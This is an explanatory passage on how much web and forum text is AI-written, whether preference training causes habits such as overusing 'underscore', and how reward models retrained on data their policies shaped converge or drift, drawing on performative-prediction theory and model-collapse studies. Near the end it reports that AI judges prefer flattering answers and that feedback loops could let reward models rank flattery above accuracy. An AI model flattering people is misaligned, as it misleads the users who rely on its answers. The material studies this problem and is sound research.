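More recent data also show less AI text on Reddit than on Medium, but more among long Reddit posts than Sun and colleagues' figure would suggest. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* reports results from Pangram's browser extension for April to June 2026. The detector classified 3% of Reddit texts of 50 to 250 words as fully AI-generated, and 13% of longer ones. On Medium, the figures were 28% and 31%. PPC Land's *LinkedIn carries 62% of flagged AI content, Pangram data shows* explains that users of the extension came across the million or so posts and agreed to share them, so the sample may differ from what the sites contain.

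The evidence for Stack Exchange covers only the first months after ChatGPT's release. In *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, Ma, He and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on 230,000 answers from November 2022 to April 2023 and flagged 3.6% as AI-written. The flagged share fell sharply in the 18 communities that banned AI answers during that period and rose slightly in the others, so a forum's rules can affect how much of its text is AI-written.

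The share of answers written by AI determines how often votes compare AI writing with human writing. If a fraction λ of answers come from AI and a developer pairs answers at random, 2λ(1 − λ) of the pairs contain one AI answer and one human answer. When λ is 39%, as on Quora, that is 48% of pairs. When λ is 2.5%, as on Reddit, it is only 5%, so most Reddit pairs would provide no evidence about whether readers prefer the AI style.

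Comments matter most here because they contain the answers that people vote on, but they are also where AI text is hardest to detect. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared advice communities with hobby communities on Reddit, before ChatGPT and in 2024–25. The AI share of posts rose 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice communities, but the study found no such difference for comments. This comparison can't measure the total AI share, because any rise common to both groups cancels out. One of the study's two detectors could barely tell human replies from those written by three of the four language models tested. The other recognized replies by GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 well, but those by DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5.2 much less reliably.

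In the forum-vote example, whether the reward model rewarded or penalized a maxim depended on whether chatbot answers won the vote. Evidence is mixed on whether real readers vote for AI text. On Medium, Sun and colleagues found that articles classified as human got more likes on average, but writers with few followers used AI most, so the difference may reflect audience size. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, compared votes on long AI and human Reddit comments within the same community and month, from 2022 to 2024. They found no consistent difference in 76 of 102 comparisons, and the AI comments did better in 25 of the other 26.

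That result is weak evidence. The researchers did not match comments by topic or by the author's popularity, and the AI comments were longer. Seven of the 26 cases came from r/teenagers, where the detector had also flagged repetitive, unpunctuated comments from before ChatGPT's release. Ten came from a relationship advice forum, where a warm and supportive tone may well help.

### How AI-written text differs

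La Cava and colleagues found that AI comments had a warmer tone than human ones. AI comments expressed more admiration and appreciation in all five types of community they studied. AI comments also expressed more emotional support in three of the five types, but less in communities devoted to debate. Human comments drew more on shared experience in all five.

Dolezal and colleagues found a similar difference on the wider web. AI-generated or AI-assisted sites had an average positive-sentiment score of 0.70, compared with 0.34 for other sites. The AI sites were also more similar to one another in meaning than the other sites were. The researchers used a model to convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its content, then calculated how similar pairs of texts were. The average similarity was 33% higher among AI sites (0.070 compared with 0.053), though both values are low on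 a scale where identical texts score 1.

Some of these differences may come from the kind of site rather than from how AI systems write. A roofing contractor's website has a cheerful tone whoever writes it, and such sites use AI more than government sites do. Dolezal and colleagues did not compare AI and human pages on the same subject. They also found that in months with more AI text, pages overall tended to be more positive (a correlation of 0.56) and more similar to each other (0.47). But anything else that changed steadily over those three years could also produce such correlations.

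The study had people check claims from the sampled pages and found no significant link between AI text and factual errors. The correlation was −0.19, so months with more AI text had slightly fewer errors, if anything. It also found no significant link between AI text and a loss of stylistic diversity (correlation 0.24). With 33 monthly samples, a correlation has to exceed about 0.34 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Its style measure was also crude. It compared which three-character sequences two texts contain, which would hardly register that both end on maxims.

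Counts of specific writing habits are more informative about style. Bestvater and colleagues counted several in pages dated after ChatGPT's release. From the first half of 2023 to the first half of 2026, em dashes rose from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words. A set of words associated with AI, including "delve", "pivotal" and "underscore", rose from 11.9 to 26.0, and constructions such as "it's not just X, it's Y" rose from 0.9 to 2.4. Some of the increase may come from people who have picked up these habits in their own writing.

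The habits spread at different times. The AI-associated words had reached 25.7 by early 2024 and then hardly changed, even though the AI share kept growing. Em dashes were no more common in early 2024 than a year before, but have doubled since. This may be because newer models use fewer of the AI-associated words and more em dashes. If so, a web crawl would contain habits from several generations of models.

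### Do these habits come from preference training?

For the feedback loop, it matters whether such habits come from training on human preferences or already exist in pretrained models. Bestvater and colleagues suggest that models overuse some features because writing such as journalism and academic prose is overrepresented in the training text. But *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) looked for causes of word overuse in training data, model architecture and algorithms and found no evidence for any of them, which left human feedback as a hypothesis.

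The same researchers, Juzek and Ward, then tested that hypothesis in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B the first halves of nearly 10,000 medical abstracts from 2020 and had them write the rest. Base was the pretrained version, and Instruct had further training that included direct preference optimization, which adjusts a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

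The Instruct version used "underscore" as a verb 125 times per million words, compared with 4 times for Base, an increase of 2,829%. Its rate for "nuanced" was 51 per million, compared with 0.6 for Base, an increase of 8,342%. The second percentage is unreliable because a rate of 0.6 per million means Base used the word only about once in the whole experiment. The broader pattern is more convincing. Of the 814 words that Instruct used significantly more than Base, 813 were also more frequent in Instruct's text than in the human-written second halves. Of 32 words that earlier research had identified as typical of AI, 28 were among those that Instruct used more than Base.

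This comparison does not isolate preference training, because Meta also trained the Instruct version on examples of good answers and for safety. Juzek and Ward therefore tested whether people prefer these words. They had Llama Instruct write many versions of the same abstracts and picked 30 pairs of similar length, in which one version had many of the suspect words and the other had few. They recruited 400 participants from countries such as Kenya and the Philippines, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. They excluded almost half of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks. The rest chose the version with more of the words in 52.4% of 4,039 choices.

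That preference is statistically significant, but it looks too small to explain the overuse alone. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a win rate of 52.4% corresponds to a bonus of ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.10 points, for an entire abstract full of such words. With τ = 0.1, the ideal policy would multiply the odds of such an abstract by about 2.6. "Underscore" became 29 times as frequent, and the same bonus could produce that increase only if τ were below 0.03. Either the optimization was very strong, something exaggerated the raters' preference, as Bharadwaj and colleagues found reward models do with jargon, or other parts of the training contributed.

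Raters chose the version with more of the overused words only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out to participants and put them off. They had removed abstracts containing "delve" and other notorious examples, so the experiment did not test those words.

Preference training is therefore probably the source of at least some of the vocabulary that has spread on the web, but how much is unknown. Comparing the same model immediately before and after preference training would separate its effect from that of the other training steps. Juzek and Ward suggest OLMo, a family of open models, as a good candidate for further work. The evidence that preference training causes the cheerful tone is even weaker. Dolezal and colleagues attribute the tone to current models being flattering and overoptimistic,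 but did not compare a pretrained model with its tuned version.

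## When does retraining on data a model has influenced converge?

If preference training did spread words such as "underscore" across the web, later reward models will learn from text that earlier ones helped to shape. Economists have worried about a similar loop in forecasting. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible because a published forecast changes what people do. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, gave a simple reply in 1954. Each possible forecast can be plotted against the outcome it would cause, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal line where forecast and outcome are equal. The forecast at that point comes true even after it is published.

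The argument proves that such a forecast exists, but not that forecasters who keep correcting themselves will reach it. Perdomo and colleagues worked out conditions under which a machine-learning model does reach it through retraining. They write θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises once the model is in use. The function D is the distribution map. A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model predicts a data point z, and the performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself causes:

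PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θ).

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. Retraining instead fits each new model to the data that the last one caused:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θₜ).

Perdomo and colleagues call the repetition of this step repeated risk minimization. It leaves a performatively stable model unchanged.

### A coin whose bias depends on the forecast

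Their simplest example is a coin. Before each toss, a forecaster sees a feature X, which is +1 or −1, and announces that the probability of heads is 1/2 + θX. The true probability is

1/2 + μX + bθX.

Here μ is the coin's own bias, and b is the feedback strength, or how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues write ε for b. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0.

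While the forecaster uses θ, the coin behaves as if its bias were μ + bθ, so retraining changes θ to μ + bθ. With μ = 0.2 and b = 0.2, retraining from zero gives 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and converges to μ/(1 − b) = 0.25. When X is +1, the forecaster then predicts a 75% chance of heads, and heads come up 75% of the time.

Another forecast has a lower loss, though. The performative risk is 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2b)θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2b), or 0.333. This forecaster predicts an 83% chance of heads when X is +1, while heads come up only 77% of the time. The forecast is less accurate, but it makes the coin more predictable, and the loss falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833. Retraining from this model would give θ = 0.267 in the next round and then move back toward 0.25.

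Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to lower performative risk. Learning fits the model to the current data, while steering changes the data so that they are easier to predict. Retraining uses only learning, although each new model changes the data as a side effect.

### The convergence theorem

The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues has three conditions and a limit on how they combine.

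- The distribution map is ε-sensitive. If the parameters of two models are a distance d apart, the data they cause are at most εd apart. The distance between data distributions is the Wasserstein-1 or earth mover's distance. It treats each distribution as a pile of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it travels.
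- The loss is β-smooth. Its gradient, the slope that training follows to adjust the parameters, changes by at most β times the change in a data point or in the parameters.
- The loss is γ-strongly convex. As a function of the parameters, it curves upwards everywhere at least as much as the parabola γθ²/2. A model at distance d from the best one therefore has an average loss at least γd²/2 higher.

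If the ratio εβ/γ is below one, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining approaches it from any start:

distance after t rounds ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵗ × initial distance.

The proof compares two deployed models a distance d apart. Sensitivity means that their data differ by at most εd, and smoothness means that the average gradient at any fixed model then differs by at most βεd between the two datasets. The model that best fits the first dataset has zero gradient there, so its gradient on the second is at most βεd. By strong convexity, it lies within βεd/γ of the model that best fits the second dataset. Retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the two models by at most εβ/γ. When that factor is below one, retraining brings any two models closer together, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that repeated retraining converges to a single model.

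In the coin example, the sensitivity is b and the squared error has β = γ = 2, so the ratio is 0.2. The distances from the stable point are 0.25, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002, each a fifth of the one before, which matches the bound exactly.

Convergence can still be too slow to matter. Reducing the distance to 1% of its initial value takes 3 rounds at a ratio of 0.2, 44 at 0.9 and 459 at 0.99. A developer who fits a new reward model four times a year would need 11 years at a ratio of 0.9.

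### What happens when a condition fails

Perdomo and colleagues show with small examples that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing.

Without strong convexity, even very weak feedback can prevent convergence. Suppose the loss is βyθ, θ must lie between −1 and 1, and deploying θ causes the outcome y = εθ. The stable point is 0. But if θ is even slightly positive, so is y, and retraining then minimizes the loss by setting θ to −1. That makes y negative, so the next round sets θ to 1. Retraining alternates between these two extremes forever because the loss is linear in θ and has no curvature to keep θ near 0. A loss with a sharp kink, which violates smoothness, can produce a similar oscillation.

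If the ratio reaches one, retraining can diverge. For example, with a squared loss and an outcome of 1 + εθ, retraining from θ = 0 gives θ = 1, 2, 3 and so on when ε = 1, and θ grows faster when ε is larger. Switching to another procedure may not help. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that once the ratio is even slightly above one, finding a stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, a problem with no known efficient algorithm.

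A jump in the distribution map can remove the stable point. Suppose the outcome is 0 if the model predicts 1/2 or more, and 1 if it predicts less. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0. Real responses often have such jumps. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of public schools in Wisconsin, which intervene when a student's predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, so the actual chance jumps at the cutoff.

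These are worst cases, and retraining often converges even when the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Perdomo and colleagues simulated loan applicants who adjust their finances to please a credit model, using records of about 18,000 people. The ratio was below one only at the weakest response they tried, ε = 0.01. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) ran a later version of the simulation, and retraining still converged at ε = 1 and ε = 25. So a ratio above one is a reason to check a loop for trouble, but it doesn't prove that the loop is unstable.

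### How far apart are stable and optimal models?

Perdomo and colleagues also bounded the distance between any stable model and any optimal one:

distance ≤ 2Lε/γ,

where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. Weak feedback or a strongly curved loss therefore keeps the two close together. For the coin with θ between 0 and 1, L is 2 and the bound is 0.4, while the actual distance is only 0.083.

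The bound limits the distance between the stable and optimal parameters, but the stable model can still have a much higher loss. For a coin with no bias of its own (μ = 0), feedback strength b = 0.9 and θ between −0.5 and 0.5, the ratio is 0.9, so the theorem applies and retraining converges to θ = 0, a forecast of 50% for every toss. The loss there is 0.25, the highest for any θ. With θ = 0.5, the model would forecast heads with certainty when X is +1, heads would come up 95% of the time, and the loss would be 0.05. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves the related result that a model's forecasts can match the observed frequencies in every subgroup while its performative risk is as high as possible.

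For a reward model, however, θ = 0 would be the right answer, like a bonus of zero when readers are indifferent to maxims. A performatively optimal reward model might lead readers to form an opinion, because predictable readers are easier to model. Likewise, the coin with μ = 0.2 would have a bias of 0.2 if no forecast influenced it, and the stable value of 0.25 is closer to that than the performatively optimal value of 0.333. Developers who want a reward model to reflect people's own judgement therefore need a stable point close to the human signal, rather than the lowest performative risk. The theorem doesn't establish whether a stable point is that close.

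### Applying the theory to reward models

The framework carries over to the reward-model loop as follows.

| In the theory | For a reward model |
|---|---|
| Deployed model θ | A reward model whose policy has published text |
| Data D(θ) | The votes, comparisons and web text available afterwards |
| Loss | How improbable people's choices are under the Bradley–Terry formula |
| Performative risk | The same loss, on the choices people make once the policy's text has spread |
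| Retraining | Fitting the next reward model to the newest data |
| Stable model | A reward model whose successor ranks all texts the same way and by the same margins |
| Sensitivity ε | How much a change in scores changes the later data |

The sensitivity combines the steps from score to policy, from policy to web, and from web to judgements, so it is weak if any of them is weak. The KL strength τ controls the step from score to policy. Under the formula for the ideal policy, raising the bonus by 0.1 increases the share of answers with a maxim by at most 5 percentage points when τ = 0.5, but by up to 25 points when τ = 0.1. As τ approaches zero, the response becomes a jump, with the policy always using a maxim if the bonus is positive and never using one if it is negative. If readers tired of maxims once they were everywhere, such a policy could alternate between always and never using them,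 like the model in the threshold example.

Of the conditions for convergence, reward models most clearly fail strong convexity. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged, so the loss is flat in that direction. On pairs where both answers have a maxim or neither does, the loss also doesn't depend on the bonus for maxims. Lee and Zrnic (2026) point out in *Partially Performative Prediction* that only the average loss needs enough curvature, not the loss on every example, so pairs where only one answer has a maxim can make up for the others. But these fall from 32% of random pairs when 20% of answers have a maxim to 2% when 99% do. A convergence guarantee that held at the start could therefore stop holding as the habit spreads.

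Developers can add curvature to the loss by penalizing large parameters. Perdomo and colleagues recommend this for convex losses that aren't strongly convex. Anagnostides and colleagues object that a penalty large enough to force the ratio below one may eliminate the meaningful stable points. The penalty suppresses real preferences as well as the feedback. In the coin example, adding θ² to the loss halves the ratio from 0.2 to 0.1, but also moves the stable point from 0.25 to 0.11, well below the coin's own bias of 0.2.

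Neural networks raise a further problem that a moderate penalty doesn't solve. Their loss has many local minima, so retraining on identical data can produce different parameters. Networks with very different parameters can also give every text the same score, so the distance between parameters, on which the theorem relies, is a poor measure of whether two reward models agree.

### When the data remember earlier models

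A distribution map makes the data depend only on the current model. This doesn't hold for a web crawl, which contains text from several generations of chatbots. Brown and colleagues replaced the distribution map with a transition map, which computes the new data from the current model and the previous data. They looked for a stable pair, meaning a model and a dataset that leave each other unchanged.

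If the new data change by at most ε per unit of change in either the previous data or the model, retraining converges when ε(1 + β/γ) is below one. With a squared loss, ε must be below 1/2, whereas the limit without memory was 1. An example shows that the stricter limit is necessary in general. Each new outcome equals 1 plus ε times the sum of the previous outcome and the current model. With ε = 0.6, retraining would settle at 2.5 if the term for the previous outcome were missing. With that term, the change from one model to the next grows by 20% each round, so retraining does not converge.

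In this example, the effect of the old data adds to that of the new model. On the web, old text may instead dilute new text. Brown and colleagues describe such a case, in which a fraction δ of the data responds to the current model and the rest stays as it was. This dilution slows the loop without changing where it converges. If δ is 0.25, the coin still converges to 0.25, but each round closes only a fifth of the remaining distance, so it takes 21 rounds instead of 3 to get within 1%. The previous data have a weight of 0.75, so the general condition doesn't cover this case, but the loop still converges.

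Delays can have a similar effect. Brown and colleagues also studied groups of people who respond to the model from one, two or more rounds ago, much as some users might still paste answers from an older chatbot. Retraining still converges under the original condition, εβ/γ < 1. In their credit simulation with three such groups, the models became accurate long before they stopped changing, unless people responded very strongly. So a reward model's good accuracy on current data is no evidence that retraining has converged.

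With memory, a model's loss depends on what came before it, so "optimal" also needs a new definition. Brown and colleagues define the optimal model as the one that would have the lowest loss if developers deployed it forever and let the data settle. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) calls this loss the long-term performative risk. Memory multiplies the bound on the distance between stable and optimal models by 1/(1 − ε), so the bound doubles at ε = 0.5.

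Brown and colleagues concede that there is no clear way to verify that a fixed transition map exists or to measure its sensitivity. People's tastes also change for reasons unrelated to any model. Lee and Zrnic allow for this by adding a share of data that no model influences, which makes convergence easier but lets the stable model move over time. Retraining can then track the stable model, and the total excess loss depends on how far that model moves. Retraining on the newest data works well when tastes change slowly, but after an abrupt change each new model is out of date by the time it is ready.

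### When many developers share one web

Several companies train reward models on largely the same web text, and each company's chatbots change that text for all of them. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (Zhang, Hou and Zhang, 2026) compares this to banks whose lending rules affect who applies to their competitors. The paper distinguishes a stable equilibrium, in which no developer can improve its model on the data it currently sees, from a Nash equilibrium, in which no developer can do better even when it takes into account how its own model would change the data.

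Narang and colleagues proved in 2023 that simultaneous retraining converges to a stable equilibrium if the squares of the developers' ratios εβ/γ add up to less than one. If every developer's ratio is 0.4, at most six developers can meet this condition.

The number of developers matters more when their effects add up than when they average out. Suppose that people's own judgement supports a bonus of 0.2 points for some feature, and that the target for the next round is 0.2 plus 0.2 times the average of all developers' current bonuses. The stable bonus is then 0.25, however many developers there are. If the target instead uses the sum of their bonuses, the stable bonus is 0.25 with one developer and 1.0 with four. With five, the bonus grows without limit. Chatbots that compete for a fixed amount of space on the web resemble the case that uses the average. Chatbots that each add to the total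 amount of AI text are closer to the case that uses the sum, but their combined effect is limited because the AI share can't exceed 100%.

### Stability from low regret

Farina and Perdomo removed every condition on how models change the data. Their result uses regret, a concept from online learning, where an algorithm chooses a new model each round. Regret is the total loss of these models minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per round tends to zero, whatever data it receives.

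Suppose a developer runs such an algorithm for T rounds, deploying each model and collecting data from it, and then makes each prediction with one of the T models picked at random. Farina and Perdomo proved that this mixture is stable to within the average regret, meaning that no single model would have an expected loss lower by more than that amount on the data the mixture causes. The result holds even if the distribution map has jumps and the feedback is arbitrarily strong.

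The proof compares the loss of any rival model with that of the deployed model in each round, on the data that the deployed model caused. By the definition of regret, the rival's average advantage on the examples the developer collected is at most the average regret. Its true average advantage differs from its advantage on those examples only by sampling error, which averages out to zero.

Retraining on all the data collected so far, instead of only the newest, is a no-regret algorithm, at least for strongly convex losses. In the threshold example, retraining on only the newest data alternates between 1 and 0 and has a loss of 1 every round, while a constant forecast of 1/2 would have had a loss of 0.25 on the same outcomes. Retraining on all past data from the same start gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and so on, approaching 1/2. A developer who keeps old crawls and preference data in the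 training set therefore comes closer to what the theorem requires than one who replaces them each time.

The theorem also extends to any number of developers. If each one uses a no-regret algorithm, the record of all their models over time is stable as a whole. The theorem also extends to data that depend on the entire history of models. In that case, the average loss of the sequence still approaches or beats that of the best fixed model on the same data.

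For reward models, the practical obstacle is finding a suitable algorithm. Farina and Perdomo's examples require convex losses. The Bradley–Terry loss is convex if developers freeze the language model and train only the small added part that outputs the score, but not if they train the whole network. For convex losses in general, the error bound for gradient descent shrinks with the square root of the number of deployments, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many deployments. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), by the same two researchers, cuts the number of deployments to roughly the number of parameters times the logarithm of the desired precision. It also proves that no method can do much better in the worst case when the required precision is high. The new method greatly reduces the deployments needed for a model with twenty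 parameters, but it doesn't help with a model that has billions.

Developers also normally release one model, not a random mixture. The second paper shows that if the ratio εβ/γ is at most one, averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture its method finds gives a single stable model. This result again requires the conditions that the regret argument had removed, including strong convexity.

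Low regret is also a much weaker property than convergence when the data depend on earlier rounds. Suppose that a reward model's bonus for maxims starts at 0.40 and rises by 25% in each of ten rounds, because the data always support a bonus 25% higher than the current one. The loop drifts rapidly, yet the squared errors of the ten bonuses add up to about a seventh of the total for the best constant bonus, so the regret is negative. The constant bonus does badly because the comparison uses the data that the rising bonuses caused, rather than what readers would have chosen if the bonus had stayed at 0.40.

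## What does the loop converge to, and how much human signal does it need?

If the reward model's bonus for maxims rises by a quarter each round, the cause may be that readers have grown fond of maxims or that the loop is feeding the model's own scores back to it. The retraining data look the same either way. Hardt represents the first explanation by the human signal s and the second by b times the deployed model's current score.

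Suppose that readers rate each text, and that its average rating while a model is in use equals the sum of these two terms. With a squared loss, the best prediction for a text is its average rating. Retraining on unlimited data therefore gives

next score = s + b × present score.

A deployed model may also change which texts are common, for example when a policy writes many maxims. The equation still holds, because training fits the right average for every text that appears, however rarely. Hardt proves that logistic loss gives the same equation if the feedback acts on the log-odds. This result covers the Bradley–Terry formula, in which differences between scores are log-odds.

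### The cases

The coin followed the same rule, with its own bias in place of s. Unless b is 1, the stable score is therefore s/(1 − b), and each round multiplies the score's distance from that value by b. The table starts with a bonus of 0.40 for maxims and varies b and s.

| b | s | First three bonuses | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 | Converges to 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.25 | Converges to 0.20 |
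| 1 | 0 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 | Stays at 0.40 forever |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 | Rises by 0.10 every round |
| 1.25 | 0 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.63 | Grows without limit |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.40, −0.10, 0.15 | Swings around 0.07 and converges to it |

In the second row, the loop converges to twice the bonus that readers' own judgement supports. At b = 0.9, it would converge to ten times that bonus. A quirk with no human support would still fade at b = 0.9, but it would take seven rounds to lose half its bonus. A developer who compares two or three generations of reward models could easily think the quirk was permanent.

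When b is above one, retraining never removes the first model's quirks from the ranking. After many rounds, the scores are proportional to the starting scores plus s/(b − 1), where s is the human signal. At b = 1.25, for example, the final ranking follows the starting scores plus four times the human signal.

### Recovering the direction of the human signal

The convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues covers only weak feedback. Hardt's main result is that retraining can also find the *direction* of the human signal when feedback is strong. Scores have the right direction if they equal s times a single positive constant. They may all be too large or too small, but they rank texts as people would.

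One method is to add a penalty of δ times the squared score to the loss. The update becomes

next score = (s + b × present score) / (1 + δ),

which converges to s/(1 + δ − b) whenever b is between zero and 1 + δ. With b = 3 and δ = 6, every score settles at a quarter of the human signal, and each round removes more than half of the remaining distance. This partly meets the objection of Anagnostides and colleagues to strong penalties, because this one shrinks all real preferences by the same factor, and a developer who knew b could reverse the shrinkage.

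Scale still matters in RLHF, because the ideal policy depends on the score divided by τ. A developer who sees the scores shrink to a quarter might cut τ to a quarter as well, to keep the policy as responsive as before. But if feedback works through the policy, a smaller τ also makes b larger. Suppose b = c/τ for some constant c. At the stable point, the score divided by τ is then

s / (τ(1 + δ) − c).

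The policy depends on τ and δ only through the product τ(1 + δ), so a penalty of δ = 1 has exactly the same effect as doubling τ. In this simple model, the penalty stabilizes the loop only because it makes the policy respond less to what people like. Cutting τ to make up for the smaller scores would undo that stabilization.

The second method, normalization, rescales the scores after each round so that their size is always 1. Hardt proves that the scores then converge to the direction of the human signal for any positive b, unless the first model is its exact opposite. Each round multiplies the tangent of half the angle between the scores and the human signal by at most b/(a + b), where a is the size of the human signal. If the feedback is nine times as strong as the signal, that factor is 0.9. A first model at a right angle to the human signal, such as one that rewards only maxims, would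 then come within 10 degrees of it in at most 24 rounds. In theory, even a weak human signal is enough, but convergence takes more rounds when the signal is weaker.

### When feedback differs between traits

These results require b to be the same for everything the reward model scores. Hardt also solves the case where b varies and each trait settles at its own s/(1 − b). The ranking can then be wrong even though every trait converges.

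Suppose people value accuracy at s = 1.0 and flattery at s = 0.3, but the feedback is b = 0.2 for accuracy and b = 0.8 for flattery. Accuracy settles at 1.0/0.8 = 1.25 and flattery at 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, so the order reverses. If both scores start from zero, accuracy stays ahead for eight rounds and flattery overtakes it in the ninth, so tests on the first few generations would show no sign of trouble.

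These numbers are invented, but there are reasons to expect stronger feedback for some traits than for others. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that AI judges pick the more flattering answer much more often than people do, so the loop probably reinforces flattery more than accuracy wherever AI systems do the judging. A trait that a policy can easily produce in every answer is also likely to spread further than one that requires knowledge.

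A penalty helps here too. With δ = 0.1, accuracy settles at 1.11 and flattery at 1.00, which puts accuracy back ahead. With δ = 1, the scores are 0.56 and 0.25, a ratio of 2.2 to 1, compared with 3.3 to 1 in the human signal. Normalization would also keep accuracy ahead, but only by about 1.6 to 1. Hardt proves that normalization recovers the exact direction under uneven feedback, but the proof assumes that the feedback doesn't change the direction of the human signal, which it does in this example.

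The score for one trait can also affect later scores for another. In the forum example, chatbot answers won votes for their content, but the reward model learned to reward their maxims. Suppose that the next bonus for maxims is 0.5 times the present bonus plus 0.1 times the score for accuracy. If the accuracy score stays at 1.25, the bonus for maxims settles at 0.25, even though readers are indifferent to maxims and every b is below one. Hardt's general formula covers such cases by replacing b with a matrix of how each score affects the data on every other trait.

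### Language models trained on their own text

For language models, Hardt finds that feedback slows the loop without amplifying anything. A language model trained on unlimited text reproduces how often each word follows each context in that text. If people wrote a share 1 − λ of the text and the current model wrote the rest, then

next frequency = (1 − λ) × human frequency + λ × present frequency.

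This is the same recursion, with b = λ and s = (1 − λ) × human frequency. Dividing s by 1 − b gives the human frequency. The frequency doesn't inflate, because AI text replaces human text instead of adding to it.

The error after t rounds is λᵗ times the initial error. With an AI share of 90%, 35% of the error remains after ten rounds. With a share of 33%, the higher estimate for English web pages, less than 4% remains after three.

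The error can vanish even if the human share shrinks towards zero, provided the share shrinks slowly enough. If it is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error vanishes because these fractions add up to infinity. If it is 1/4, then 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the initial error remains.

Convergence is much slower when developers keep all their old data. The current model already matches the accumulated pool, so only new human text changes the pool's frequencies. If human text makes up a constant fraction h of each addition, the error after t rounds falls roughly as t^(−h). With 10% human text, halving the error takes 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as many rounds. If 65% of new text were human, in line with what Dolezal and colleagues found for new websites in mid-2025, halving the error would take about three times as many.

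Suppose the first pool is as large as each later addition and people wrote 10% of each addition. After ten rounds, 81% of the initial error remains if each model learns from all the data so far, compared with 35% if it learns only from the newest mixture. This is a drawback of keeping all the data, which did well in Farina and Perdomo's regret analysis. It matters only if the original pool was already skewed, because the first model has no initial error if people wrote the whole pool.

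The analysis also assumes that AI text on the web is an unbiased sample of what the pretrained model would write. But most published AI text comes from policies that developers have already trained against a reward, and people choose which of it to post. Suppose that people end 10% of their answers with a maxim, and that reward training always multiplies the odds of a maxim by 2.25, as in the earlier example. If AI systems wrote 30% of the answers, maxims would settle at 16% of all answers. If they wrote 90%, maxims would settle at 84%.

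### Model collapse and limited samples

When λ = 1, each model learns only from the previous one, and Hardt's equation predicts that nothing changes. This seems to contradict the best-known experiments on the subject. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on their predecessors' text get steadily worse. They call this model collapse. The models first lose rare content, and in the late stage their output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data.

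The difference is the number of samples. Nearly all of Hardt's results assume unlimited data, while Shumailov and colleagues identify finite sampling as the main cause of collapse. A fact found in one of every 10,000 sentences has a 37% chance of being missing from a sample of 10,000. If it is missing, a model that learns only from that sample and reproduces it exactly can never write the fact. The frequency of common content also varies by chance from one round to the next. If a habit appears in 10% of answers and nothing favours or disfavours it, its expected frequency stays at 10%, as Hardt's equation predicts. But its actual frequency changes at random until the habit appears in every answer (a 10% chance) or in none.

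This wandering is slow when there are many samples. With a million answers per round, a habit found in 10% of them typically moves by about 0.03 percentage points. Hardt's assumption of unlimited data therefore introduces little error for common habits of style. It is a poor assumption for rare content, including the few answers that lack an almost universal habit. People need those answers in order to vote against the habit.

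Shumailov and colleagues also tested OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it write continuations, fine-tuned the next model on those, and repeated this for nine generations. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. The first model had a perplexity of 34. When later generations trained on no original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance degraded only slightly. The researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, so some of the lost variety probably comes from that choice rather than from retraining.

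In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when new data are added to the old instead of replacing them. They found an exact solution for linear regression, in a setup where each model's predictions, plus fresh random noise, become training data for the next model.

- If each dataset replaces the last, the noise adds up, and after n rounds the error is n times that of the first model.
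- If all data accumulate, the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the total when it arrives. Its noise therefore adds 1/i² to the squared error. These fractions add up to at most π²/6, so the error never exceeds about 1.64 times that of the first model.

Keeping the original data stops the error from growing, while a larger dataset alone only slows the growth. If developers replace the data each round with a fully generated set as large as the accumulated one, the error grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. After 100 rounds, it is about 5 times the first model's error, compared with 1.6 times for accumulation and 100 times for plain replacement.

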